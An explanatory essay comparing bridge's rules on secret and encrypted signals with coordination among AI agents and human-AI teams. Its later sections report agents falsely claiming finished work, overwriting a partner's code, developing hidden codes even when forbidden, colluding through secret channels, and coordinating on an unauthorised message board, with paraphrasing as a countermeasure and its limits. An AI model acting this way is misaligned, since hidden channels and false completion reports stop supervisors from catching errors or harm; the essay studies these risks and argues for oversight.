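Training on Hanabi can make a language model a better player without making it more like a human partner. Ramesh and colleagues improved a small model's scores by up to 156% by training it on games played by other language models, with a language model rating the moves. This training does not favour the conventions used by hanab.live players. Other researchers have used a language model to turn people's written instructions into guidance for training a smaller agent, which could teach the agent a particular group's conventions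 directly.

*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) describes a benchmark that scores models on both game results and their written explanations of the reasoning behind hints. The explanation scores could help distinguish a model that misreads its partner from one that understands the hint and then plays badly. But the partners in the tests by Ramesh and Dizdarević were all programs, and people may react to a language model's mistakes as strongly as they did to Other-Play's.

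## Why do partnership games forbid secret signals?

In bridge, a pair would benefit from a code that only they could read, because their opponents hear every bid and see every card played. The rules are designed to prevent such codes. Hanabi has no opponents, so a team loses nothing if everyone at the table knows its conventions, and the players of hanab.live publish theirs.

### What bridge partners may tell each other

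Under Law 73 of the Laws of Duplicate Bridge, the World Bridge Federation's rules for tournament play, partners may communicate only through their calls (bids, passes, doubles and redoubles) and the cards they play. They must make these without special emphasis and without deliberate haste or hesitation. A player may still try to fool the opponents with a misleading bid or card, provided that no concealed understanding with their partner protects the deception. The code dates from 2017, but the federation rewrote Law 73 from January 2024, and the Polish Bridge Union (PZBS) reproduces the new text in *Communication, Tempo and Deception*.

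Until 2024, Law 73 called a prearranged illegal code "the gravest possible offense", a phrase that still appears in the WBF's *Commentary on the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2019). The new version of the law prohibits every means of communication other than calls and plays.

Law 40, which PZBS reproduces in *Partnership Understandings*, lets partners agree on what their calls and plays mean but requires them to make those agreements available to the opponents. Agreements include habits that partners have picked up from each other without discussing them. If an opponent asks about a bid, the bidder's partner must disclose everything they know about it from partnership agreement or experience, but needn't explain what bridge players in general could work out. For example, a player whose partner opens one no-trump must say that it shows 15 to 17 points, but doesn't have to calculate how many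 points that leaves for everyone else.

The information must also come from the current deal. *Encrypted bidding*, a 2018 forum thread by fromageGB, opens with a hypothetical bid whose meaning depends on whether the pair played the first contract of the previous round. New opponents couldn't know that, and Law 40 forbids the method even if the pair explains it.

A new code is due in 2027. In *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2027*, Kelso invited suggestions until June 2023 on behalf of the WBF's laws committee, and said the committee expected to focus more on wording than on substantive changes. In June 2026 the WBF's website still listed the 2017 Laws, and no new code seems to have appeared since.

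### Hesitations and prearranged codes

Partners can leak information without meaning to. In one of the commentary's examples, South thinks for a while before bidding a small slam (a contract to take twelve of the thirteen tricks), and North raises to a grand slam, which needs all thirteen. A player with nothing to spare has little to think about, so the pause suggests that South has extra strength. The pair takes all thirteen tricks, but if the tournament director decides that North could reasonably have passed, they score only a small slam with an extra trick.

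South did nothing wrong by pausing to think, but North must carefully avoid taking advantage of the pause. The opponents may draw conclusions from it at their own risk. Players may not fake a pause to mislead opponents, for example by hesitating before playing their only card in a suit.

Partners can also agree on a secret code in advance. In 2015, according to the WBF, some world-class players "appeared to have regularly and deliberately exchanged illicit information". Players who studied videos of championship matches reported that some defenders seemed to tell their partners something about their hands by how they laid down a card or placed the tray that holds the deal. By laying a card upright or sideways, a defender can answer one yes-or-no question on every trick without the opponents knowing about the code.

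The WBF's committee conceded that no set of laws can stop a determined cheat, so it recommended uniform procedures. Players who must handle the cards in one prescribed way have fewer chances to signal by varying how they do it. The 2017 Laws also require cards with symmetrical backs, because a card with a single logo looks different when turned round.

Since January 2024 there has also been a Law 89, which the English Bridge Union (EBU, 2024) describes as new. Under the text in PZBS's *Prohibited Behaviour and Reprehensible Conduct*, even an attempt to pass information by prohibited means is an offence, whether or not partner acts on it and whatever the result on the deal. Authorities may base a finding on statistics, such as a significant correlation between a player's manner and their own cards, or a correlation between a player's odd choices and the cards held by partner or an opponent.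 Investigators can therefore make a case without finding out how the information was passed, for example against a defender whose strange leads keep hitting partner's strong suit.

Suppose investigators suspect that a defender lays a card upright when holding the queen of the suit and sideways otherwise. If an innocent player's card placement has a 50% chance of fitting this code on each deal, it will fit on at least 18 of 20 deals about once in 5,000 tries. But investigators who comb through videos may try many combinations of habits and cards. With a thousand combinations, the chance that at least one fits this well by luck is about 18%. They can avoid this problem by writing down the suspected code first and then testing it on deals they haven't yet examined. Law 89 doesn't specify a significance level.

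### A key made of five spades

An encrypted signal doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. The partners disclose their method in full and signal with an ordinary card played at an ordinary speed, but declarer can't read the signal.

| | Do the opponents know the method? | Can they read the message? | Status in bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed convention | Yes | Usually | Legal, subject to local limits |
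| Unintended hesitation | There is no method | Often | Partner must not use it, opponents may |
| Prearranged secret channel | No | No | Offence under Law 89 |
| Encrypted signal | Yes | Not until they find the key | Banned in card play by several authorities |

Suppose that South, the declarer, has shown exactly five spades in the auction and that dummy has three. West and East hold the other five, so one of them has more spades than the other. Each defender can tell which by looking at their own hand. If South has no other clue, either defender is equally likely to have more.

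The defenders, West and East, can use which of them has more spades as a key to their signals. In standard signalling, a high card encourages partner to continue a suit and a low card discourages it. "Upside-down" signals reverse these meanings. West and East agree that whoever has more spades will signal in the standard way and whoever has fewer will signal upside down, and they tell South about this agreement.

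Say that a defender encourages hearts when holding the queen and discourages without it. West leads a heart, and East, who has two spades and no heart queen, plays the nine. West has three spades, so West knows that East has two, turns the signal upside down and reads the nine as discouraging. South sees the same card and knows the same rules:

| | East has the heart queen | East doesn't have it |
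|---|---|---|
| East has more spades than West | High card | Low card |
| East has fewer spades than West | Low card | High card |

East plays a high card in two of the four cases, either with the queen and more spades than West or with no queen and fewer spades. The four cases aren't equally likely, because a long spade suit leaves less room for other cards. If South has no other clue to which defender has the queen, East has it about 46% of the time with more spades than West and 54% of the time with fewer. But the two cases that produce a high card are equally likely (½ × 46% each), so the chance that East has the queen is 50% both before and after the card is played. With an open signal, South would have known for certain whether East had it.

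South can attack the key in several ways. If evidence from the auction makes East 70% likely to have more spades, the high card makes the queen about 70% likely. South can also play spades to see how they split. In an example from the forum thread *Encrypted signal* (2013), the key is a 3–2 split in trumps, so the signal stays hidden only until declarer draws trumps. Reusing a key also weakens it. If East uses the same key to signal in diamonds and plays high both times, South learns that East likes both suits or neither.

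Signalling can even leave the defenders worse off than not signalling. If the heart queen turns up in West's hand, South can infer that East's high card was discouraging. East therefore has fewer spades, and West is more likely to hold any spade honour that South is missing.

While the key stays secret, the defenders can signal to each other without helping declarer. In the earlier example, where the team gains *g* if partner finds an important card and loses *l* if declarer does, silence was worth (*g* − *l*)/2 on average and an open signal *g* − *l*. An encrypted signal is worth *g* − *l*/2, because partner is always right and declarer is right only half of the time. If each guess is worth one trick, silence and an open signal both gain nothing on average, and an encrypted signal gains half a trick. The defenders also have no reason to lie, even when *l* is larger than *g*, because declarer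 learns nothing from a true signal.

The spade split serves the same purpose as the secret coin in a correlated team plan, because declarer can know how often each way of reading the cards will apply without knowing which one applies now. This comparison is an inference from the definitions, and bridge writers don't seem to make it. It isn't exact, because declarer can discover the spade split by playing the suit, whereas a coin tossed before the deal would be unrelated to the cards. The coin would also break Law 40, since it doesn't come from the current deal. The spade split comes from the deal, so a pair that discloses its method seems to comply, and the authorities that dislike encrypted signals have had to ban them separately. They can probably do so under the same law, which lets them disallow any agreement that many players in the tournament might not readily understand.

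### Winkler's cryptology

The mathematician Peter Winkler worked out most of these methods around 1980. In *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence Part I*, he says that he and a writer called Benjamin independently discovered encrypted defensive signals. He also wrote about the subject for cryptologists in *The Advent of Cryptology in the Game of Bridge* (1983).

Winkler's simplest model has three cards, a king, a queen and a jack, dealt to players A, B and C. A wants to answer a yes-or-no question for B while C listens. If C lets slip that they hold the jack, A can say, "The answer is yes if I have the king and no if I have the queen." B understands the answer because B holds the other card, but C doesn't know which card A has. Winkler calls this a passive key, because the opponent supplied it.

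Without C's help, A and B can try to make an active key. A, who has the king, announces, "I have the king or the queen." If B has the queen, B says the same, and they have their key. If B has the jack, which from A's point of view happens half of the time, the attempt fails and A doesn't send the message.

Winkler used active keys to encrypt bidding. In one convention, a response of three no-trumps to partner's major-suit opening agrees that suit as trumps and promises either its ace or its king. An opener who is interested in a slam can then bid four diamonds. If the opener has the king, this bid shows a high card or a shortage that controls diamonds. If the opener has the ace, it denies one. Responder can tell which meaning applies from their own trump honour. The opponent who leads first may have to guess between a suit in which the bidders are strong and one in which they are weak.

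In *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence Part IV*, Winkler thought the most valuable use of these techniques in defence was an opening lead against three no-trumps that only partner could read. In his example, South has shown four hearts and dummy has three, so the defenders hold six between them, and either both have an odd number or both have an even number. Before play starts, each case has almost exactly a 50% chance. A leader with an odd number of hearts leads the third- or fifth-highest card of the chosen suit, and one with an even number leads the fourth-highest.

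West, with three hearts, leads the three of diamonds from a suit of five. Dummy has the two, so the three is West's lowest diamond. East also has three hearts, works out that West's number is odd, and concludes that West probably led from five. South doesn't know whether West has four diamonds or five. If West has four, South can safely give up a trick to the ace of hearts, because the defence takes only that trick and three diamonds. If West has five, the defence also takes a fourth diamond and defeats the contract, so South must risk a spade finesse instead.

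Winkler acknowledged that encrypted leads can fail. If South could have played out the key suit before deciding, South could have read the lead, though the defenders would then be no worse off than with an ordinary lead. Winkler used the term "turning the key" for when declarer reads the lead from the cards in view and deduces the distribution of the key suit. He advised against encrypting leads from honour combinations, which declarers can often recognise.

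### Where the ban begins

The American Contract Bridge League publishes charts of permitted methods, and all four charts in force since June 2025 ban encrypted signals. ACBL (2025) defines an encrypted signal as one in which the meaning of the card order, high or low, depends on something only the defenders know. Its examples include the spade key above and an agreement that, after declarer runs out of a suit, the defender with the lowest remaining small card in that suit switches to upside-down signals.

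A pair may still base the meaning of a signal on private information. Suppose dummy has a long, strong suit without the ace and no other way to win a trick. The defender with the ace needs to know how many cards declarer holds in the suit to decide when to take the ace. The other defender therefore signals length, while the one with the ace signals something else. Declarer may not know who has the ace, and so may not know whether a high card is a length signal. The ACBL allows this. It also allows pairs to change methods on a fixed schedule, such as standard signals on the first trick and upside-down signals afterwards, because declarer can follow the schedule too.

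Bridge players have questioned this distinction. In the 2014 forum thread *What's the problem with encrypted signals?*, cherdano asked how the agreement about dummy's suit differed logically from a banned one, and PhantomSac answered that it didn't.

Another poster, helene_t, suggested an agreement to signal whether one's total number of red cards is odd or even. This can encrypt a message about diamonds, even though it sounds like an ordinary length signal and specifies no key. If declarer has shown four hearts and dummy has three, each defender can work out how many hearts the other has, and so whether the other's number of diamonds is odd or even. Declarer doesn't know how the remaining hearts are split and therefore can't decode the signal.

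Andy Bowles replied that an authority could prohibit the reworded version too. That is true, but someone has to recognise it first, and innocent habits can have the same effect. According to a reply to Painter (2012), in *A Strange Laws & Theory Problem*, England's rules once had a written exception to their ban for a particular length signal. In fromageGB's thread, a poster called hrothgar wrote that the ACBL had adopted its definition from him, though he would have preferred it to refer to a prearranged key that depends on specific features of the hand. That wording might deal better with the red-card signal, where the issue is which facts the partners use to decode the card.

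The ban is also narrower than the reasons for it, since it covers only leading, following suit and discarding. The two charts for experienced players list disallowed bidding agreements, and neither includes encrypted bidding. Partners commonly use bids that only one side can fully decode, such as a reply that shows either no aces or three. The partner who asked can nearly always tell which from their own hand. Winkler's slam convention goes much further because the bidders deliberately set up a key, yet it appears to be legal, unlike the five-spade signal. A post in *A strange laws theory problem* (2012) said that England had no restriction on encrypted bidding either.

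### Is a disclosed code unfair?

The case for the ban begins with disclosure. Rainer Herrmann argued in the 2014 thread that declarer should in principle have the same access to a signal's meaning as the defenders, and that only the luck of the cards should make it harder for one side to interpret. Explaining the method to declarer achieves nothing if only the defenders ever have the key needed to decode the signals.

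Herrmann was answering ArtK78, who had argued on the opening page of *What's the problem with encrypted signals?* (2014) that the defenders disclose everything they have agreed and keep back only the number of cards in their hands, which no player has to reveal. Winkler had made the same point with aces. If you hold three aces and your partner shows one, you know which one it is, but you needn't tell the opponents. In Winkler's short story *My Night at the Cryppie Club*, a visitor to a bridge club run by code-breakers asks what a bid means. He is told that it is competitive if the bidder has the ace of spades and invites a higher contract otherwise. When he shouts to know which it is, the director has him thrown out.

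ArtK78's argument seems correct as a reading of the disclosure rules, which entitle opponents to know a pair's agreements but not its cards. Encrypted signals favour defenders over declarers, but not one pair over another, since every pair could learn them and defends about half the time. Herrmann compared the defenders' advantage to letting them see dummy before the opening lead.

Another poster on the thread's opening page objected that encryption would make a different and worse game. Much of the interest of defence is in deciding whether to signal honestly or to mislead declarer at the risk of misleading partner, while declarer has to guess which signals to believe. With encryption, the defenders no longer face that decision. Bowles thought this would make a better game. No theorem settles which game is better, but the earlier calculations support the point about the defenders' decision,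 since the term for what declarer learns from the signal drops out as long as declarer doesn't know the key.

Encrypted signals also raise practical problems. ArtK78's sample explanation for opponents ran to seven sentences, and Adam Meyerson replied that needing such a long explanation was a good argument for banning the method, though he allowed that a simpler one might escape a ban. Another poster guessed, without measurements, that encrypted signals would slow good players down by 20% to 40%. A defender who pauses to work out whether their signals are normal or reversed may also give partner information through the pause. ACBL already lets officials forbid a pair any carding method that the pair can't play at an even tempo.

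The weakest argument for the ban is that encryption would make cheating harder to detect. One poster claimed that nobody could catch a pair who departed from their encrypted agreement and acted on a pause or gesture instead. But hrothgar pointed out that the key is secret only during the deal. Once the hands are face up, a director can check every signal against the stated method, as with ordinary signals. In a case like those of 2015, investigators also have all the cards afterwards, but they must work out the method themselves because the partners never declared one.

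### What Hanabi and spades allow

Hanabi has no opponents, so a team can use any code for its hints. The five-player code that Cox and colleagues based on the hat puzzle would count as encrypted if an opponent who couldn't see the hands heard the hints.

In Hanabi, players may describe one another's cards only by spending hint tokens, because a team that could speak freely would have no puzzle to solve. Players could get around this limit with tone of voice and pauses, as in bridge, but they would be cheating only themselves, so each group can decide how strict to be.

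In partnership spades, opponents overhear everything, including the limited discussion of bids that some groups allow. Encrypted signals would be harder to arrange than in bridge, where defenders can see dummy and, once they know declarer's length in a suit, can work out their partner's length. Spades has no dummy, so partners can be sure how the remaining cards of a suit are divided between them only after both opponents have run out of it, and by then the deal may be nearly over.

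Yet spades also has a legal private channel. After a blind nil bid, the partners exchange cards face down, and each learns something about the other's hand that the opponents don't. But the opponents know about the exchange, and either side may attempt it if it is willing to risk the points for the nil.

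## What does this imply for AI teammates of humans?

An AI system that helps a doctor choose a treatment or writes software with an engineer has no fixed score or short list of legal moves, but the card games still suggest four requirements for it. Its developers should test it with partners it has never met, because its performance with copies of itself is a poor guide to its performance with anyone else. It should stay predictable after updates. It should be able to explain what its messages and actions convey, as bridge players must do for their opponents. Agents that work together should not share channels that the people responsible for them can't read. Researchers have studied all four requirements outside games, though some better than others.

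### Skilled alone, weaker in a team

Most benchmarks for language models measure one model working alone. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skill at working alone carries over to teamwork. Each of its 652 programming tasks asks for two additions to the same open-source program. Two agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) each write one addition in their own copy of the program, and they can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge their changes and test both additions. The additions can always coexist, but in 77% of tasks the researchers' own solutions to the two halves conflict, so the agents have to work out who will change what.

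Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about a quarter of the tasks, while a single agent that wrote both additions completed nearly half. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Both agents in each pair ran on the same model. Copies of a Hanabi program play very well together because they trained together, but two copies of a language model have probably had little practice as a pair, and in this test they cooperated more like strangers.

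Dividing work makes people less effective too, so some of the loss might be unavoidable. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues tested pairs of human developers, who solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for the agents. The best models failed together about half of the time even when each agent could complete its own half alone, so weak coding can't be the whole explanation. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, so success rates have probably risen. Only new tests could show whether the gap between one agent and two has narrowed.

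In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) paired models with copies of themselves and with different models. Two agents must find a route through a six-by-six maze. Each gets a map with half of the cells hidden, and they must agree on every move, but they can discuss it in any way they like. The score is roughly the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covers, so 1 means they reach it. Nearly all of the 32 models scored lower with a copy of themselves than alone. About two-thirds of the models could combine two half-maps alone without a significant loss in score, so that wasn't the main obstacle.

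| Models A and B | A with its copy | B with its copy | Together, A opens | Together, B opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The mixed pairs that included o3 or Grok 3 mini scored between what the two models scored with their own copies. Their scores did not collapse as those of self-play agents do in Hanabi cross-play. The two weak models in the last row scored slightly lower together than with their own copies, but the difference was little more than the margin of error.

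Who opened the conversation also mattered. When GPT-4.1 mini began with a vague message, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a step or two ahead, instead of first establishing the whole map. Davidson and colleagues didn't include people in their experiments, but they point out that people usually open conversations with AI systems, so a vague request might hold back a capable model in the same way.

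*TeamBench* (2026) included forty sessions that gave people and agents separate roles. People who worked with agents often fell into quickly approving the agents' work. All-human teams put more effort into finding out what one member knew and another didn't. Pass rates alone didn't reveal this difference. Agent teams did better than a single agent on tasks where the single agent struggled, and worse on tasks where it already did well.

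The largest body of evidence about people working with AI comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers more than 100 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Both use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

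| Average result of a person working with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, the person or the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Suppose a person answers 70% of questions correctly, an AI system answers 90%, and the two together answer 85%. A developer who compared the team only with the person would call the 15-point gain a success, although the team would have scored 5 points higher by accepting all of the system's answers.

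The shortfall in the 2026 figures is less certain than the gain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI system alone, and experiments that include such a test may differ from those that don't. Results also varied enormously between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the same pattern appeared in two sets of studies that barely overlap, so it probably isn't an artifact of one collection.

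Teams did better by both comparisons when the person and the system handled different parts of the task. Paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. These are only correlations across experiments that differ in many ways, but the finding about online workers is a reason for developers to test a system with more than one kind of user, much as a Hanabi agent can be tested with both Rank Bot and Color Bot.

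### A better system can make a worse team

In many workplaces, an AI system recommends and a person decides. Through experience with one version of the system, the person learns when to accept its recommendations. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when the developer replaces that version with a more accurate one.

In one example, a doctor uses a system that predicts whether a patient will have to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

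Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor sees 1,000 patients, and the old version of the system makes 50 mistakes, all among the 100 patients with kidney disease. She has noticed this, so she judges those 100 herself, always correctly, and accepts the system's recommendation for the other 900. Together they get every case right. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but they all concern elderly patients among the 900. She accepts all 20, and she still spends time on the 100 kidney patients. The system's correct predictions have risen from 950 to 980, but the team's correct decisions have fallen from 1,000 to 980.

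Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means the new version makes no new mistakes. The doctor's update scores 930/950, or about 0.98, which sounds harmless. The table compares it with two other updates that make the same number of mistakes.

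| Version | Correct predictions | Compatibility score | Correct decisions by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 950 | – | 1,000 |
| 20 new mistakes, on elderly patients she doesn't check | 980 | 0.98 | 980 |
| 20 new mistakes, on kidney patients she checks | 980 | 0.98 | 1,000 |
| 20 of the old version's mistakes, and no new ones | 980 | 1 | 1,000 |

The score counts new mistakes whether or not the person would catch them. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a "locally compatible" update, which makes no new mistakes in cases where a particular user trusts the system. Of the three updates, only the one that makes mistakes on elderly patients fails this condition. But a developer with many users can't easily find out when each of them trusts the system, so the developer has to use the overall score instead.

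The researchers tested the idea with online workers, who classified 150 objects as defective or not with the help of an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. Workers who accepted its advice earned 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them and earn nothing. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so workers couldn't get better at judging the objects and could only learn where the adviser went wrong, for example on blue squares.

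After 75 objects, some workers' adviser improved to 85% accuracy. When it made only some of its old mistakes (for example, on small blue squares), the workers earned more. When it made new mistakes, they earned less than workers whose adviser never improved, because they had to learn its weak points again.

New mistakes do so much harm because of how workers are paid. Over a hundred objects, a worker who knows exactly when to trust the adviser earns $3.20 if it is right 80% of the time and $3.40 if it is right 85% of the time. Each wrong recommendation the worker accepts costs 16 cents, so accepting two per hundred objects lowers the $3.40 to $3.08, less than the worker would have earned with the old adviser. The same update would have done less harm if the penalty for errors were smaller.

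Ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every model, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

Developers can reduce this problem by changing what they train for. A model normally learns by minimising a loss, a number that grows with its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty for mistakes on examples that the old model got right, so the loss on those examples counts 1 + λ times. Raising λ from zero at first improved compatibility with little drop in accuracy, but the last gains in compatibility came with large drops.

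A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adapted the penalty to each user. In one test, the best version for each group of users improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 13% on average, but by less than 4% for some groups and by 60% for another.

The harm from an update is partly temporary, since the workers' results levelled off again once they learned the new adviser's weak points. It may also be hard to measure for a chat assistant, whose answers aren't simply right or wrong. But developers could count the tasks that the old version completed but the new one fails, and tell users which kinds of task those are. A bridge player who changes the meaning of a bid likewise has to tell their partner, even if the new meaning is better.

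### Explaining what an action means

Bridge players have to explain their partnership agreements but don't have to reveal their cards. For an AI teammate, the equivalent of those agreements is whatever a reader needs to know to understand its messages, such as which units it uses or whether "done" means that it has run the tests.

The maze experiments contain a clear failure of this kind. Two copies of Grok 3 described positions as pairs of numbers, but one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. The start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so neither position exposed the mismatch. One agent then reported a wall at (1, 2), where the other had described a clear path. Two correct maps of one maze can't disagree about a cell, so the contradiction was a sign that something was wrong, but the agent that had described a path accepted that the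 cell was a wall.

When o3 opened a conversation, it stated its convention for describing positions, with row 0 and column 0 at the top left and the row given first. When o3 wrote only the opening message and GPT-4.1 mini then took over its seat, the pair scored substantially higher than two copies of GPT-4.1 mini. Davidson and colleagues also found, across many pairs, that scores were higher when the agents had established such basics. Similarly, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that an explicit protocol roughly doubled the performance of models that had failed for lack of competence, in a setting where agents could share information without losing anything by it.

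Clear messages aren't always enough, though. Khatua and colleagues read through fifty failures by pairs of coding agents. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its plan and the other carried on as if it hadn't. Another 32% came from broken commitments, and only 26% from breakdowns in communication such as unanswered questions. In one case, an agent said it would add a check at particular lines of the program and later reported the work as complete, but the code was missing. Its partner couldn't see the first agent's copy of the program and had relied on the claim.

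Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents back up such claims with something the partner can inspect, such as the changed lines pasted into the message. Bridge has a similar safeguard, since players can check a signal against the cards after the deal.

In bridge, the bidder's partner explains the bid, so a wrong explanation reveals that the pair don't understand each other. People who work with AI agents could likewise have the receiver of an important message say what it thinks the message means. If the agents in the maze had done this for one cell next to the start, they might have noticed that they were reading the numbers in opposite orders.

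For people working with AI, the evidence is weaker. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI systems that explained their output (p = 0.002). But the experiments weren't designed to isolate the effect of explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link when the human-AI team is compared with the better of the human or the AI alone. Explaining a recommendation also differs from explaining what a message means. A doctor can read three good reasons for a prediction without learning whether "high risk" means a 30% chance or an 80% one.

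Explanations could even make a team worse if people find them so convincing that they stop checking. The quick approvals in *TeamBench* show that people sometimes stop checking, but not that explanations were the cause.

### Channels that people can't read

The cooperation failures described so far are what *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls miscoordination, one of its three kinds of failure alongside conflict and collusion. Hanabi agents with clashing codes, for example, share a goal but don't reach it. In collusion, agents cooperate well at someone else's expense. The paper also lists seven factors that raise the risks, including unequal information and problems of commitment and trust, both of which appeared in the programming tests.

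Collusion is hardest to detect when it is hidden inside ordinary messages, a practice called steganography. The five-player Hanabi code based on the hat puzzle hides instructions in ordinary hints, so an onlooker who read only the literal content of a hint would not notice them.

Agents may develop hidden codes without any intention to deceive. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments by Motwani and colleagues in which agents could develop such communication without any reward for it, and even when their instructions forbade it. The survey attributes this to training, which strengthens covert messages if they help the agents do better at their joint task. Self-play in Hanabi strengthens private codes in the same way.

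The survey suggests countermeasures for future research. Developers could limit agents' access to encryption services, filter their training data, or have a program paraphrase each message before it reaches the other agent. Paraphrasing removes codes that depend on the exact choice of words, as Other-Play removes codes that depend on particular colours in Hanabi. But some arbitrary codes survived Other-Play, and paraphrasing probably has a similar limit. Paraphrasing also makes messages less precise, which may matter if the agents discuss line numbers or doses.

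*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studied a simpler case, in which two players of a bluffing game accepted the offer of a secret channel. Over 31 games they exchanged 1,869 messages, which included pacts against the other players. Words such as "secret" or "private" appeared in 45% of the messages. This is weak evidence of the players' intentions, since the researchers had supplied the channel and some of the vocabulary may have come from its description. The messages were in plain language, so anyone with access to the logs could read them.

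The AI evaluation organisation METR described a case outside such experiments in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI agents involved in a July 2026 incident had coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

The case for banning encrypted signals in bridge was that knowing the method is little use to an opponent who can't read the message. The same reasoning applies more strongly to people who supervise AI agents. If supervisors know that agents may be using a code but can't decode it, they can't catch the agents' mistakes or stop them from doing harm.

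Bridge opponents can at least decode an encrypted signal after the deal. To do the same, supervisors would need a complete record of the agents' messages and the means to interpret it. Such records would help them investigate, but agents that act within seconds may do damage before anyone reads a log.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Card games restrict what partners may tell each other, but most real teams can talk as much as they like. In theory, that lets partners with a common goal do as well as a single player. The pairs of coding agents could communicate almost without limit, yet they did about half as well as one agent.

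Khatua and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without messaging, and success rates didn't differ significantly. Messages reduced clashing edits, and pairs that opened with a plan clashed in 29.4% of tasks, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. But the agents used up to a fifth of their actions on messages, and they mostly settled where each would edit, not how the two additions should fit together. In one task, they agreed on line numbers but never discussed the values their code should use.

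Human pairs succeed, which suggests that this is a weakness of the agents and not of conversation. Conventions matter less in an office than at a card table because coworkers, unlike bridge partners, can ask each other what they meant. Conventions still matter when there is no time to ask, such as when a driver supervising a partly automated car has to know at once what a warning means.

Card games also give every player the same clear goal, or at least a goal that everyone knows. An AI system's developer may have goals of its own, and a person who asks the system for help may not have worked out what they want. Skill at reading signals doesn't help if the sender hasn't decided what to communicate. Davidson and colleagues compare the system's task to that of a librarian, who often has to find out what a reader needs before looking for a book.

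Agents may also fail to help each other when they understand each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight leading models were told to cooperate and had nothing to lose by helping. Some still cooperated poorly, and small rewards for sharing information improved their results. A better convention wouldn't have fixed this problem. A person and an AI system also aren't equals in the way that bridge partners are. The person usually has the right to overrule the system or switch it off, and a teammate that maximised a shared score would have no reason to respect a decision that lowered the score.

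Privacy is the most serious objection to applying bridge's rules about secret signals to AI agents. Bridge opponents are entitled to understand every signal. But when a hospital's agent sends a patient's diagnosis to a specialist's agent to arrange an appointment, both sides should encrypt the message, because the patient has a right to keep the diagnosis from most people who might intercept it.

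The requirement therefore has to specify who must be able to read a channel. In this example, that could be the clinicians responsible for the patient and an auditor with a reason to look. Even this limited access creates privacy risks, because each additional reader could leak the information, and a company that can read everything its agents write can also learn a great deal about its customers. Bridge is not a useful guide here, since nobody is harmed when the players see the cards after the deal.

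People and language models already share a language, whereas two Hanabi programs start with only colours and ranks. This is probably why language models from different companies could solve mazes together on their first attempt. But a shared language does not settle every convention, such as whether the row or the column comes first, and fluent messages can make these gaps harder to notice.

Hao Zhu, who worked on *CooperBench*, expected agents that write good English to coordinate more closely, but found that their fluency often hid failures, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that a planned edit would conflict with its own work. The partner replied in detail to the warning, then made the edit anyway and overwrote the other agent's code. When a Hanabi player misreads a hint and plays the wrong card, they lose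 a life immediately, and both partners know that something has gone wrong. The researchers discovered the coding agents' misunderstanding only when they merged the two halves of the program.
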